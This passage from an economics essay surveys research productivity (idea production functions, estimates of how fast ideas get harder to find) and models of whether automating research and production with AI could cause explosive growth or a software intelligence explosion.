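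MacAskill and Moorhouse then asked how much effort would have to grow to fit a century of progress, at recent rates, into ten years. They used an idea production function that allows for duplicated work and for ideas becoming harder to find, and got a 600-fold increase, a little less than one doubling a year. Jones's returns of one-third give almost the same result. With those returns, 600 times the effort improves technology by a factor of about 8.4, the cube root of 600, which would take 108 years at 2% a year.

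The table applies Jones's one-third to each way of adding effort.

| Change | Research effort multiplied by | Technology eventually multiplied by | Equivalent years of 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many women as men do research | 1.4 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Every region has as many researchers per person as Europe and Northern America | 2.9 | 1.4 | 18 |
| The world spends the same share of output on R&D as Israel | 3.4 | 1.5 | 21 |
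| AI research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years | 10 million | 215 | 271 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's own model gives over 300 years of progress for the last row. Either way, the gap between people and machines is so wide that the forecast could be too high by a factor of thousands and civilisation would still make a century of progress in a decade.

Such a decade would need only a one-time speed-up, since research effort that grows fivefold every year eventually gives very fast but steady growth.

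The weakest assumption in the calculation is that research consists entirely of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledged that it also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that take a fixed time. To allow for this, they raised the required increase in effort from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, still far below the increase they forecast. They argued that abundant thinking would allow much better experiments, and that simulations could replace some experiments. They added that rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and similar fields could raise average progress to a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics did not advance. They concluded that a century of progress in a decade was more likely than not.

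The tenfold allowance is a guess, and it assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. The average across fields is also a questionable measure of civilisation's progress, because a century's worth of advances in mathematics would not by itself cure a disease or build a power station.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones modelled research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some by machines and some by people. In this model, a small improvement in the machines speeds up progress only in proportion to their share of the research budget. If that share is a fifth, doubling the machines' ability speeds up progress by less than 15%, and each further doubling adds less. With people still doing the remaining tasks, a ten-million-fold increase in machine thinking might achieve little more than a thousandfold one.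 Whether machines could bring about a century of progress in a decade therefore depends on how much of the research process they can take over, as well as on how many of them there are.

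## Does more research effort buy faster progress?

Jones's figure of one-third for the returns to research comes from an equation he proposed in 1995, which economists now commonly use to estimate the effect of adding researchers. The equation separates how much more a larger workforce discovers from how much harder discovery becomes as technology advances. If discovery becomes harder at all, a permanent increase in researchers speeds up progress only temporarily. Economists disagree about whether discovery does become harder, and by how much.

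### The idea production function

The equation first appeared in Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

change in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is again the level of technology. L is research effort, usually the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ sets the duplication penalty. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries in a year. If it is one half, they make only about 1.4 times as many, because some of them duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating.

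The last term describes how existing technology affects new research. Technology helps because researchers use microscopes, computers and earlier findings, but it also hinders because people tend to make the easier discoveries first, leaving harder ones. When β is 1, these effects cancel, and a team of fixed size adds the same amount to technology every year. The help outweighs the hindrance when β is below 1, and the opposite is true when β is above 1.

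Progress in percentage terms is harder to sustain. Dividing both sides by A gives

rate of progress = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is above zero, a fixed team's percentage rate of progress falls as technology advances. This is true even when β is between 0 and 1, so that past discoveries make the next one easier. The team then adds more each year than the year before, but the total level of technology grows faster in percentage terms than the yearly addition does.

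### Why steady progress needs a growing workforce

If the number of researchers never changes, technology cannot sustain even exponential growth, as Ord points out. If technology starts out improving by 2% a year and β is 3.1, a common estimate for the United States, the growth rate halves in 16 years. Technology then takes about 120 years to double, instead of 35 at a steady 2%, and over 1,000 more to double again.

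Now let the number of researchers grow by n% a year. The top of the fraction, L^λ, grows by about λ × n% a year. If technology improves by g% a year, the bottom, A^β, grows by about β × g%. The rate of progress stays level only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, which means that

g = (λ/β) × n

The growth rate of technology therefore equals the growth rate of the research workforce multiplied by the returns to research. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, a workforce growing by 3.1% a year sustains progress of 1% a year. Progress tends towards this rate. If technology is improving faster, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top and progress slows, and if it is improving more slowly, progress speeds up.

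In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy gives a version without algebra. He measures technology by the energy a civilisation can use, and counts each tenfold increase as one step. Each step takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the last, but the number of inventors doubles every century, so civilisation climbs one step per century. If the number of inventors grew twice as fast, civilisation would climb two steps per century. If it stopped growing, each step would take twice as long as the one before.

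### A tenfold increase in researchers

Suppose the number of researchers in a country has been growing by 3.1% a year and its technology by 1%. The number of researchers rises tenfold overnight, then keeps growing by 3.1% a year. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, the equation gives these results.

| Years after the increase | Rate of progress (% a year) | Technology compared with no increase |
|---|---|---|
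| 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 times |
| 5 | 4.4 | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 times |
| 25 | 1.7 | 1.8 times |
| 50 | 1.2 | 2.0 times |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.1 times |

Progress is ten times as fast at first, but more than half of the boost is gone within four years. Technology ends up 2.1 times as advanced as it would have been (10 raised to the power 1/3.1) and improves no faster than before. The country is then about 75 years ahead of its old path, which is how long its research workforce would have taken to grow tenfold at 3.1% a year. The sudden increase has therefore brought forward progress that would have happened anyway.

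These results depend heavily on β. If β were 0.2, the same tenfold increase would eventually raise technology 100,000-fold. The boost would also last far longer, with growth in Jones's example taking 203 years to fall from 2% to 1.5%, instead of 14.

The duplication penalty matters less to the final outcome, because historical data mainly let us estimate the ratio of λ to β. If λ is one half, the same data imply a β of about 1.55. Ten times the researchers would then make progress only 3.2 times as fast at first, but the boost would fade more slowly and technology would still end up 2.1 times as advanced.

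The result also holds in a model that includes more than researchers. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) include machinery and R&D spending, and find that devoting more resources to research changes the long-run level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Progress in their model can also go in cycles. If ideas become hard enough to find, new knowledge fails to replace what becomes obsolete, the stock of knowledge shrinks, and discovery gets easier again. They describe the numbers that produce these cycles as a theoretical stress test, not an estimate of any real economy.

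### How much harder are ideas to find?

The best-known evidence on β is in Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the effective number of researchers, which is R&D spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. A laboratory that spends a hundred such wages therefore counts as a hundred researchers. Suppose λ is 1. If research productivity falls as technology advances, β must be above zero, and when progress is steady, β is the growth rate of the effective number of researchers divided by the growth rate of technology.

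"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress in the American economy as a whole by total factor productivity. Productivity growth has been stable or falling since the 1930s, while the effective number of researchers has risen more than twentyfold. Each researcher therefore adds less than a twentieth as much to the growth rate as in the 1930s. The estimate that β is about 3 comes from these figures.

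Computer chips provide a cleaner test, because engineers can count transistors directly. Between 1971 and 2010, the number that fit on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, which is growth of roughly 35% a year. By 2010, keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If each researcher had stayed as productive as before, chip density would have been growing by more than 600% a year.

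The research effort behind Moore's law grew by about 7% a year while chip density grew by about 35%, and dividing the first by the second gives a β of 0.2. This makes chips the mildest case that Bloom and colleagues studied, although people often cite them as proof of how hard research has become. Research productivity fell 18-fold, but density doubled about 20 times over the same period.

Bloom and colleagues also studied yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and the sales and other results of individual firms. They found that β was above zero in almost every case and averaged about 3. The table shows what the estimates imply if λ is 1.

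| Technology | β | Extra researchers needed to keep the same pace after technology doubles | Eventual effect of ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 1.15 times as many | 100,000 times |
| American economy | 3.1 | 8.6 times as many | 2.1 times |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | 64 to 128 times as many | 1.4 to 1.5 times |

The farm and medical figures are rougher than those for chips, because yields also depend on fertiliser and weather, and death rates on how many people smoke. But the wide range suggests that the same increase in effort would do far more for some technologies than for others.

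### Romer's alternative

Jones's equation was a modification of a model that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990, for which Romer later won a Nobel Prize. Romer assumed that λ is 1 and β is zero:

change in A = δ × L × A

The rate of progress is then δ × L. Ten times as many researchers would make technology improve ten times as fast, permanently. Kremer made the same assumption in his simple model of ancient populations.

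Romer knew that a larger stock of knowledge might make discovery harder, but saw no sign of it in recent history. Jones replied that the number of researchers in industrial countries had grown enormously without a matching rise in growth. The United States has more than twenty times as many researchers as it had in the 1930s, so Romer's equation implies that American technology should be improving more than twenty times as fast as it was then.

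Research productivity has fallen both within individual products, such as computer chips, and across the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues chose their case studies partly to test some economists' defence of the model, which is that a larger economy has more kinds of products, so the number of researchers working on each one might stay the same even though the total rises. If that were right, research productivity should have held steady within each product. The economy-wide fall is evidence against another possible defence, that every technology gets harder to improve while new ones keep opening up, because research productivity should then have held up overall.

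There is also a theoretical reason to doubt Romer's version: it works only if β is exactly zero. If β is slightly above zero, a constant research workforce produces ever slower percentage growth, and if β is slightly below zero, it produces explosive growth. Jones's model also needs an exact proportion, since it assumes that population grows by a constant percentage. He defends this assumption by arguing that people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their number, but that does not guarantee that the percentage will stay above zero.

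### Are ideas getting harder to find, or growth?

Bloom and colleagues infer how hard ideas are to find from the growth that follows, so anything else that slows growth makes β look larger. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the difficulty of finding ideas from other causes of slow growth by using patents to measure ideas. They linked American patents to confidential Census records of nearly all private employers between 1977 and 2021. Over this period, R&D spending tripled after inflation while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same puzzle Bloom and colleagues had described.

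Fort and colleagues found that the number of patents per dollar of R&D rose. This ratio fell among publicly listed companies, which earlier studies often relied on, but those companies account for a shrinking share of patents. Patents have also become more responsive to spending. A firm that raised its R&D spending by 10% went on to get about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the 2010s.

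Firms may now be patenting more trivial inventions, so Fort and colleagues also counted how often other firms cited each patent, and how many patents were breakthroughs, meaning that their wording differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. Both measures rose relative to R&D spending. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also increased their sales per worker faster, and this link did not weaken over time. But the part of growth that a firm's own patents could not explain declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be learning less from one another's ideas, and that regulation or a lack of competition could also be holding growth back.

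Whether these results contradict diminishing returns depends on what a patent represents. If each patent adds a fixed amount to technology, patents per researcher will rise as technology advances when β is below 1, and fall when it is above 1. The results would then count against a β of 3 but be compatible with 0.5, at which each percentage improvement still gets harder. With a β of 0.5, ten times the researchers would eventually make technology 100 times as advanced, compared with about twice as advanced with a β of 3. But if each patent improves technology by a fixed percentage, any β above zero should make patents per researcher fall, so the rise would count against diminishing returns altogether.

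We cannot tell from patents which reading is right, and many inventions are never patented. Trade secrets and better management might have become harder to come by while patents became easier. Fort and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the steady link between patents and growth makes it less of a worry. Their findings weaken the case for a β as high as 3 in the economy as a whole. They have less bearing on chips, where Bloom and colleagues measured the technology itself rather than the money firms made from it.

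Under two other explanations, research has not become less productive within firms or laboratories. A study of American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), found that an extra dollar of R&D now raises a firm's productivity by more than it used to. But the gains become obsolete sooner, as rivals overtake the firm. If so, part of any extra effort goes into replacing improvements that firms recently made.

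Growiec, McAdam and Mućk argue that researchers have lacked equipment. Using American patent applications from 1968 to 2019, they estimate that the productivity of research workers, allowing for the equipment they had, rose by about 1% a year. They also find that researchers and equipment are poor substitutes for each other. In their equation, adding researchers to a fixed stock of equipment eventually adds almost nothing to research output. If this is right, an increase in research effort would have to include more equipment as well as more researchers.

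The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank where Goldschlag works, explains in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* why the dispute matters for AI. If Bloom and colleagues are right, the answer to slow growth is more and better researchers. If Fort and colleagues are right, something other than a shortage of ideas is holding growth back. Extra researchers could still be useful in that case, since patents are as strongly correlated with growth as ever, but even a very large number of them could disappoint if nobody dealt with the other causes.

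### Could measurement errors explain the pattern?

Research effort and progress are both measured with error. Some existing work has been relabelled as R&D, and the average quality of researchers may also have changed. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that as research expands, it draws in people who are less suited to it, which lowers researchers' average productivity for a time even if ideas are no harder to find. Productivity statistics, meanwhile, may miss some of the benefits of new technology.

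These errors could change β greatly. The growth rates that Fernald and Jones used imply a β of 2.6 if λ is 1. Ten times the researchers would then eventually make technology 2.4 times as advanced. If half the growth in researchers was only relabelling, β falls to 1.3 and the multiple rises to 5.8. If ideas also grew one percentage point a year faster than the statistics show, β falls to 0.8 and the multiple rises to about 17.

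Getting β down to zero is much harder. The statistics could not just miss the same amount of growth every year, because in Romer's equation, growth rises in proportion to the number of researchers. Research effort has tripled since 1977, so by that equation growth should have risen from 2% to 6%. The statistics would have to understate annual growth by four percentage points more now than they did in 1977.

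A weaker version of Romer's model is harder to rule out. Suppose that β is zero but duplication is severe, with λ at one quarter. Tripling research effort would then have raised growth only from 2% to 2.6%, and a modest error in the statistics could hide that. Fort and colleagues found a responsiveness of between about one quarter and one half within firms, which makes such heavy duplication plausible, though the figure for the whole economy may differ. If λ is one quarter, ten times as many researchers would make progress 1.8 times as fast permanently, but progress would not keep accelerating.

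### How far effort alone can go

The evidence favours a β above zero, though it may be well below 3. A single increase in research effort therefore speeds up progress temporarily and leaves technology permanently better. The gain can still be large. In the tenfold example, people have more than twice the technology they would otherwise have had, and most of the gain arrives within 25 years.

The rate of progress rises permanently only if the research workforce grows faster permanently. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, the number of researchers would have to grow by 6.2% a year instead of 3.1% to raise progress from 1% to 2% a year. It would then double about every 11 years. At that rate, if total employment stayed the same, every worker in the average OECD country would be a researcher after about 75 years.

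Better researchers could substitute for more researchers for a time, but Jones doubts that education can keep improving them. If each year of study makes a researcher 5% more productive, 20 years make them about 2.7 times as productive as someone with no study, and the next generation gains no more from the same 20 years. Quality would keep growing exponentially only if children whose parents knew twice as much also learned twice as much in every hour of school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that they do.

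For progress to keep accelerating, the growth rate of research effort must itself keep rising. For progress to go from 1% to 2% and then to 4% a year, the number of researchers would have to grow by 3.1%, then 6.2%, then 12.4% a year. No country could keep that up by training more people, so lasting acceleration would require research that itself adds to the research workforce.

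## What changes when machines do the research?

Automated research could expand its own workforce. Extra economic output now does almost nothing to increase the number of human scientists, but it can pay for more computers to run machine researchers, which creates an economic feedback loop. Research that improves chips and programs creates a second, technological loop, because each computer can then do more research. Whether these loops make progress accelerate depends on how quickly discoveries get harder and how much of the work people still have to do.

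### Solomonoff's calculation

Solomonoff's 1985 model contains both loops in a very simple form. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or machine. Once there were as many machine computer scientists as human ones, the cost would start halving every two years.

The time the equations take to reach infinity depends on spending. Solomonoff calculated 4.6 years if each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human computer science community. A tenth of that budget gave about 11 years, and a hundredth gave 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time less than five times as long, because falling costs soon matter more than the amount spent. In the 11-year case, he thought it very likely that research capacity would grow at least 100-fold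 before the equations broke down. He compared the effect to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, lasers, digital computers and the rest of a century's inventions in a single year.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a simpler version in 1996, in a mailing-list exchange with Hanson. Computing power doubles every two years. Once machines as able as human researchers take over, it doubles every two years of *their* time. After one doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one calendar year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The infinite series adds up to four years.

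Hanson had suggested that each gain in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to achieve it. He later added that computing power is not the same as intelligence. Two years after that, Yudkowsky described the series as an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible scenario. He accepted that nothing justified extrapolating the doubling time forever or assuming that machines would have exactly human abilities.

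Both calculations assume that a doubling always takes the same amount of researchers' time, however advanced the technology already is. That is Romer's assumption, with λ at 1 and β at zero, and the history of computer chips contradicts it. Both also treat research as pure thought, although a mind that runs a thousand times faster still has to wait for a factory to make the next chip. Solomonoff's calculation includes the cost of hardware, but in Yudkowsky's series new chips replace the old ones instantly and at no cost.

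### The loop with diminishing returns

The idea production function shows what happens to the loop when discovery gets harder. Suppose machines do all the research, and let C be the computing power they run on. If technology that is twice as good gets twice as much research out of each computer, research effort L equals C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

change in A = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

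With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A was 1 − β. Machine researchers add λ to it, because each advance now also enlarges the research effort. Dividing by A gives

rate of progress = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, progress accelerates only if the returns to research, λ/β, exceed 1. The table shows the outcome for several values of β when λ is 1.

| β | Fixed human workforce: each doubling takes | Machine researchers, fixed computing power: each doubling takes | Time to infinity with machines, if the first doubling takes 2 years |
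|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | as long as the last | 0.5 times as long | 4 years |
| 0.2 (chips) | 1.15 times as long | 0.57 times as long | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as long | 0.71 times as long | 6.8 years |
| 1 | 2 times as long | as long as the last | never |
| 3.1 (American economy) | 8.6 times as long | 4.3 times as long | never |

The top row is Yudkowsky's series. Diminishing returns as mild as those in chip research barely delay it. If returns diminish at the rate usually estimated for the American economy, progress still slows down, but less sharply than it would without the loop.

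The dispute over β therefore matters far more for machine researchers than for human ones. When people do the research, extra effort yields more if β is 0.5 instead of 3.1, but progress still slows if the workforce stops growing. With machines, progress would accelerate if β were 0.5 and fade if it were 3.1. Fort and colleagues' patent results are compatible with 0.5, and plausible corrections for measurement error brought the economy-wide figure down to 0.8, which would also be low enough for progress to accelerate.

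Treating technology as a single quantity is a problem because a better battery or vaccine does not make a computer do more research. In the model in Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), better technology instead increases research through investment. It raises output, and a constant share of output goes into new machines, some of which do research. The rate of progress again depends on A^(λ−β). With returns to research of about one-third, automating research alone would not sustain even exponential growth if the population stayed constant. If the population grew, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from one-third to one-half of the population growth rate.

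That is a modest change in the long run, but the transition could still be rapid. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of those chips had been doubling about every ten months for six years. Spending on information-processing equipment is under 2% of American output, so it could grow a lot before a shortage of people to build the chips limited it.

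### Would machines face the same returns?

Economists estimated λ and β from human researchers, and both might be more favourable for machines. People exchange ideas slowly, by talking and writing, whereas the parts of one large computer system can share everything. Doubling the size of such a system might therefore involve less duplicated work than doubling a department, which would raise λ. Solomonoff similarly remarked, in an afterthought to his paper, that two experts in one head are better than two in one room. A machine able to consider many existing ideas at once might also find combinations that people miss, which would lower β.

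Ekerdt and Wu found that expanding research draws in less able people. Machines would also avoid this problem, because a firm can run any number of copies of its best system. According to Trammell and Korinek, removing the effect of declining researcher ability from the data raises the estimated returns to research from about one-third to three-fifths, which is still below the 1 that acceleration requires.

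However, machines might do no better than people. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra researchers soon have nothing to do, and progress has a maximum speed however many machines there are. Aghion, Jones and Jones point out that easy discoveries would run out for machines too, since replacing the fishermen with AI "wouldn't change what is in the pond".

Automation could also weaken firms' incentive to fund research. A firm pays for research because it expects to profit until a rival overtakes it. If machines made inventions follow one another almost instantly, no invention would stay ahead long enough to repay its cost. In one version of the model, innovation has two stages, and people must still do the second. Speeding up the first stage then discourages investment in the second, and growth can fall. Public funding or prizes could overcome this problem, since it arises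 when firms fund research for profit.

### Partial and complete automation

In the cases discussed so far, machines do every research task. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) examine what happens when machines do only some. They model research, as Benjamin Jones later did, as a set of tasks that must all be done. More work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another, so the tasks humans still do determine the pace of research.

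The arithmetic is easiest in the extreme case where no task can make up for another. Suppose machines take over half the tasks and do more than enough of each. The same people can then spend twice as long on each remaining task, so research output doubles. The table shows the eventual effect on technology, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1.

| Share of research tasks that machines do | Research effort multiplied by | Technology eventually multiplied by |
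|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.4 |

Each of these is a single gain, and the extra speed fades as it did after the tenfold increase in human researchers.

A lasting increase in the rate of progress requires machines to keep taking over more tasks. If they took over 3.1% of the remaining human tasks every year, effective research effort would grow by about an extra 3.1% a year, and technology would improve by an extra 1% a year. After a century, people would be doing about 4% of the original tasks. Aghion and colleagues note that machines already sequence genomes, analyse data and solve mathematical problems that researchers once solved themselves. Some of the past century's steady growth may therefore have come from such automation.

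Once machines take over the last task, human labour no longer limits research. Research effort then grows with the stock of machines, which grows with output. In this case, Aghion and colleagues prove that technology reaches infinity at a finite date, provided that β is below 1. Explosive growth in their main model requires complete automation, but with β at 3.1, even complete automation would not produce it.

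Complete automation is no longer necessary if tasks can replace one another more easily. In what economists call a Cobb–Douglas relationship, doubling the machines' work always raises output by the same percentage, however scarce human work has become. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can then explode while people still do some of the tasks in both research and production. If β is 0.5 and machines do half the tasks in each, the loop has twice the strength it needs. If β is 3.1, machines would have to do about 76% of the tasks in each.

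### Why 13% might be enough

The threshold is much lower when a model treats computing separately from other technology. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, divide the economy into four kinds of work: producing goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H), and research on all other technology (A). Growth in their model is explosive if

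f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of workers' tasks that AI does in that kind of work. Each β measures how quickly that technology gets harder to improve, with λ set to 1. Capital's share of income is α, so 1 − α is labour's share, about 60% in the United States.

To see where the condition comes from, imagine that the number of AI workers rises by 1%, and count how many further AI workers that pays for or makes possible:

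- **Software research.** Effort rises by f_S%, which eventually makes software f_S/β_S% more efficient. The same chips can then run that many more AI workers.
- **Hardware research.** Chips become f_H/β_H% better, with the same effect for each dollar spent on them.
- **Production.** Output eventually rises by f_Y%, once firms have bought the ordinary machinery to go with the extra workers. At a constant rate of investment, spending on computers rises equally.
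- **Other research.** General technology improves by f_A/β_A%. Dividing by 1 − α allows for the extra machinery that higher output pays for, and the resulting gain in output buys more computers.

If these gains add up to more than 1%, each pass through the loop produces a larger increase than the last. The next table uses a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for other technology.

| Kind of work | Gain if AI did every task (%) | Gain if AI did 13.3% of tasks (%) |
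|---|---|---|
| Production | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Software research | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Hardware research | 5.00 | 0.67 |
| Other research | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Total | 7.54 | 1.00 |

Growth would therefore become explosive if AI did a little over 13% of workers' tasks in every part of the economy. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson and colleagues add that automating 8% would double the steady rate of growth. The effect on growth is far from proportional to the share of tasks automated, so an economy could be most of the way to the threshold before anyone saw a dramatic change.

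Chips supply two-thirds of the total, so the 13% figure depends heavily on the estimate that β for hardware is 0.2. If β were 0.4, the threshold would be 20%, and if it were 1, 28%. Trammell and Korinek caution that this estimate is based on attributing all progress in chips to the chip industry's own researchers. If advances in other industries helped, the returns to chip research alone are smaller than the estimate suggests.

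In the paper, Davidson and colleagues also fit a simulation to recent trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, and the model reaches infinity within six years. That 5% matters because, with β at 1, software research alone puts the economy exactly on the condition's threshold, and the other 5% raises the total to 1.33.

The 13% and 8% figures and the six-year simulation all assume that no task becomes a bottleneck. They use the Cobb–Douglas relationship, in which each doubling of AI workers raises output by the same proportion, however many there already are and even if they can do only 13% of the tasks. This is hard to believe for very large numbers, because a million virtual statisticians would not help a laboratory that has run out of technicians. If human tasks are bottlenecks, each further increase in AI workers adds less, and growth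 can trail off. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode in that case if machines take over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth.

The exact percentages are therefore not very informative about the real economy. The differences between kinds of work are more useful. Automating a task in hardware research strengthens the loop five times as much as automating one in production, and about nine times as much as automating one in research outside computing.

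### Would automating production matter more?

Machines that could do factory work, construction and transport could help to build copies of themselves, so the economic loop would run without any research. Trammell and Korinek show that if such machines could fully replace workers in production, capital would grow exponentially even if technology did not improve. If technology also improved steadily, each machine could build more machines per year than before, and growth would accelerate without becoming infinite at any finite date. In their example, robots double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

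Production has an advantage over research because ideas get harder to find, while the thousandth robot takes no more work to build than the first, as long as land and materials are available. Scarce resources would weaken the feedback loop, but its effect could still be large. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income. If their share were 5% and total factor productivity rose by 1% a year, automating all production would eventually raise economic growth from about 1.5% a year to 20%.

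In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used historical data to argue that automating production across the economy will matter more than automating R&D. American output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. By official estimates, private R&D contributed 0.2 percentage points of this. Erdil and Barnett doubled that figure to include public research, which brings R&D's share to only about a fifth of the growth. Extra capital per worker accounts for around half, and the remainder includes better management and skills learned on the job.

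This accounting probably understates research's contribution, because it counts extra capital as a separate cause of growth. Firms buy more machinery partly because new technology makes it worth having. If the growth from that extra capital is attributed to technology, as in Jones's accounts, the contribution of R&D rises from 0.4 to about 0.7 percentage points, or 35% of the total. Jones attributed far more than that to research.

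Erdil and Barnett also estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, some five times as much as 1% more R&D does. Even using Bloom and colleagues' estimates, they calculate that R&D has only half the effect of labour. Automating ordinary jobs would therefore add more in total than automating research. But the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so by their own figures, each dollar's worth of labour added to research raises output about four times as much as one added elsewhere. If AI workers were scarce at first, society would gain most by putting them into research, although much of the benefit would go to firms other than the one paying for them.

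Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is too varied to be automated early. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six required nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The other four important tasks involved handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples, running instruments, and planning and directing studies. A system able to do all that could already do many ordinary jobs, so they expect automation to spread widely before it takes over science.

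That may be right for medicine, but it is less convincing for research that people do entirely on computers. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI research may be among the first jobs to be automated because its salaries are high, it is lightly regulated and mistakes do little harm. It also points out that Erdil and Barnett left out chip research, which is the strongest link in Davidson and colleagues' condition.

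### How the loops combine

Automating research makes each machine more productive, and automating production increases the number of machines. Either can make up for weakness in the other. The table applies Davidson and colleagues' condition to several combinations, again assuming no bottlenecks. Growth is explosive when the total is above 1.

| Work that AI does | Total |
|---|---|
| All research outside computing | 0.54 |
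| Half of production | 0.50 |
| All research outside computing and half of production | 1.04 |
| All production | 1.00 |
| All software research | 1.00 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 |

The top three rows show that two feedback loops can together produce explosive growth even when each would fade on its own. Research outside computing has such steep diminishing returns that automating all of it is not enough to cause explosive growth. If machines also did half of production, each discovery would raise output more, and more of that output would go back into research. Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion in general terms. In their model, fully automating both production and research produces explosive growth even if ideas rapidly become harder to find, unless natural resources become a serious constraint.

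Researchers learn from what happens when people build and use things, as well as from thinking. Trammell and Korinek suggest that this information may grow only as fast as the economy does. If so, even brilliant machine researchers would eventually run short of new information unless the rest of the economy was growing too.

A speed-up that began in research might therefore fade if research remained the only automated activity. But Trammell and Korinek argue that automated research would bring forward the invention of machines able to do physical work. The speed-up could last long enough to automate production, and the economic loop would then sustain it. Erdil and Barnett expect causation to run mainly the other way, with a larger automated economy building the infrastructure that experiments need.

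The two routes would look different in economic statistics. If production were leading, investment in robots and computers should take a growing share of all investment, and owners of capital should receive a growing share of income. The economist William Nordhaus proposed such tests in 2021 and found little sign that explosive growth was approaching. Trammell and Korinek describe work that updated the tests to 2025 and reached the same conclusion. An examination of the supply chains for robots and computers also found little evidence of approaching explosive growth. These results are evidence against a production-led acceleration having begun by 2025. They are much weaker evidence against a research-led one, which could start inside a few AI companies and progress far before it visibly affected national output.

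## Could AI research speed up first, and would the rest follow?

A research-led acceleration would most probably begin in AI research, because better AI can be used immediately to do more AI research. Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure whether this feedback loop could sustain itself. Some of their estimates imply that it could, and others that it could not. Even if it could, progress in other fields might not speed up, because an AI system can become very good at improving AI without becoming equally good at medicine or engineering.

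### Why a loop might start there

AI research is mostly digital, and much of it has clear measures of success, such as how much computing a program needs to reach a given test score. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's and would gain a large competitive advantage by automating it. Its co-authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security).

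Better software also comes into use quickly. A company can run an improved model in its own laboratories almost at once, while a better chip design needs years of manufacturing and construction.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This estimate assumes that systems as able as human experts would need no more computation than today's. The first ones might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of human thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

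### Returns to software research

That warning comes from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, they examined what would happen to this loop if AI did all the software side of AI research while the stock of computer hardware stayed fixed. Software here means everything except the hardware, including algorithms, training data and ways of getting more out of a finished model.

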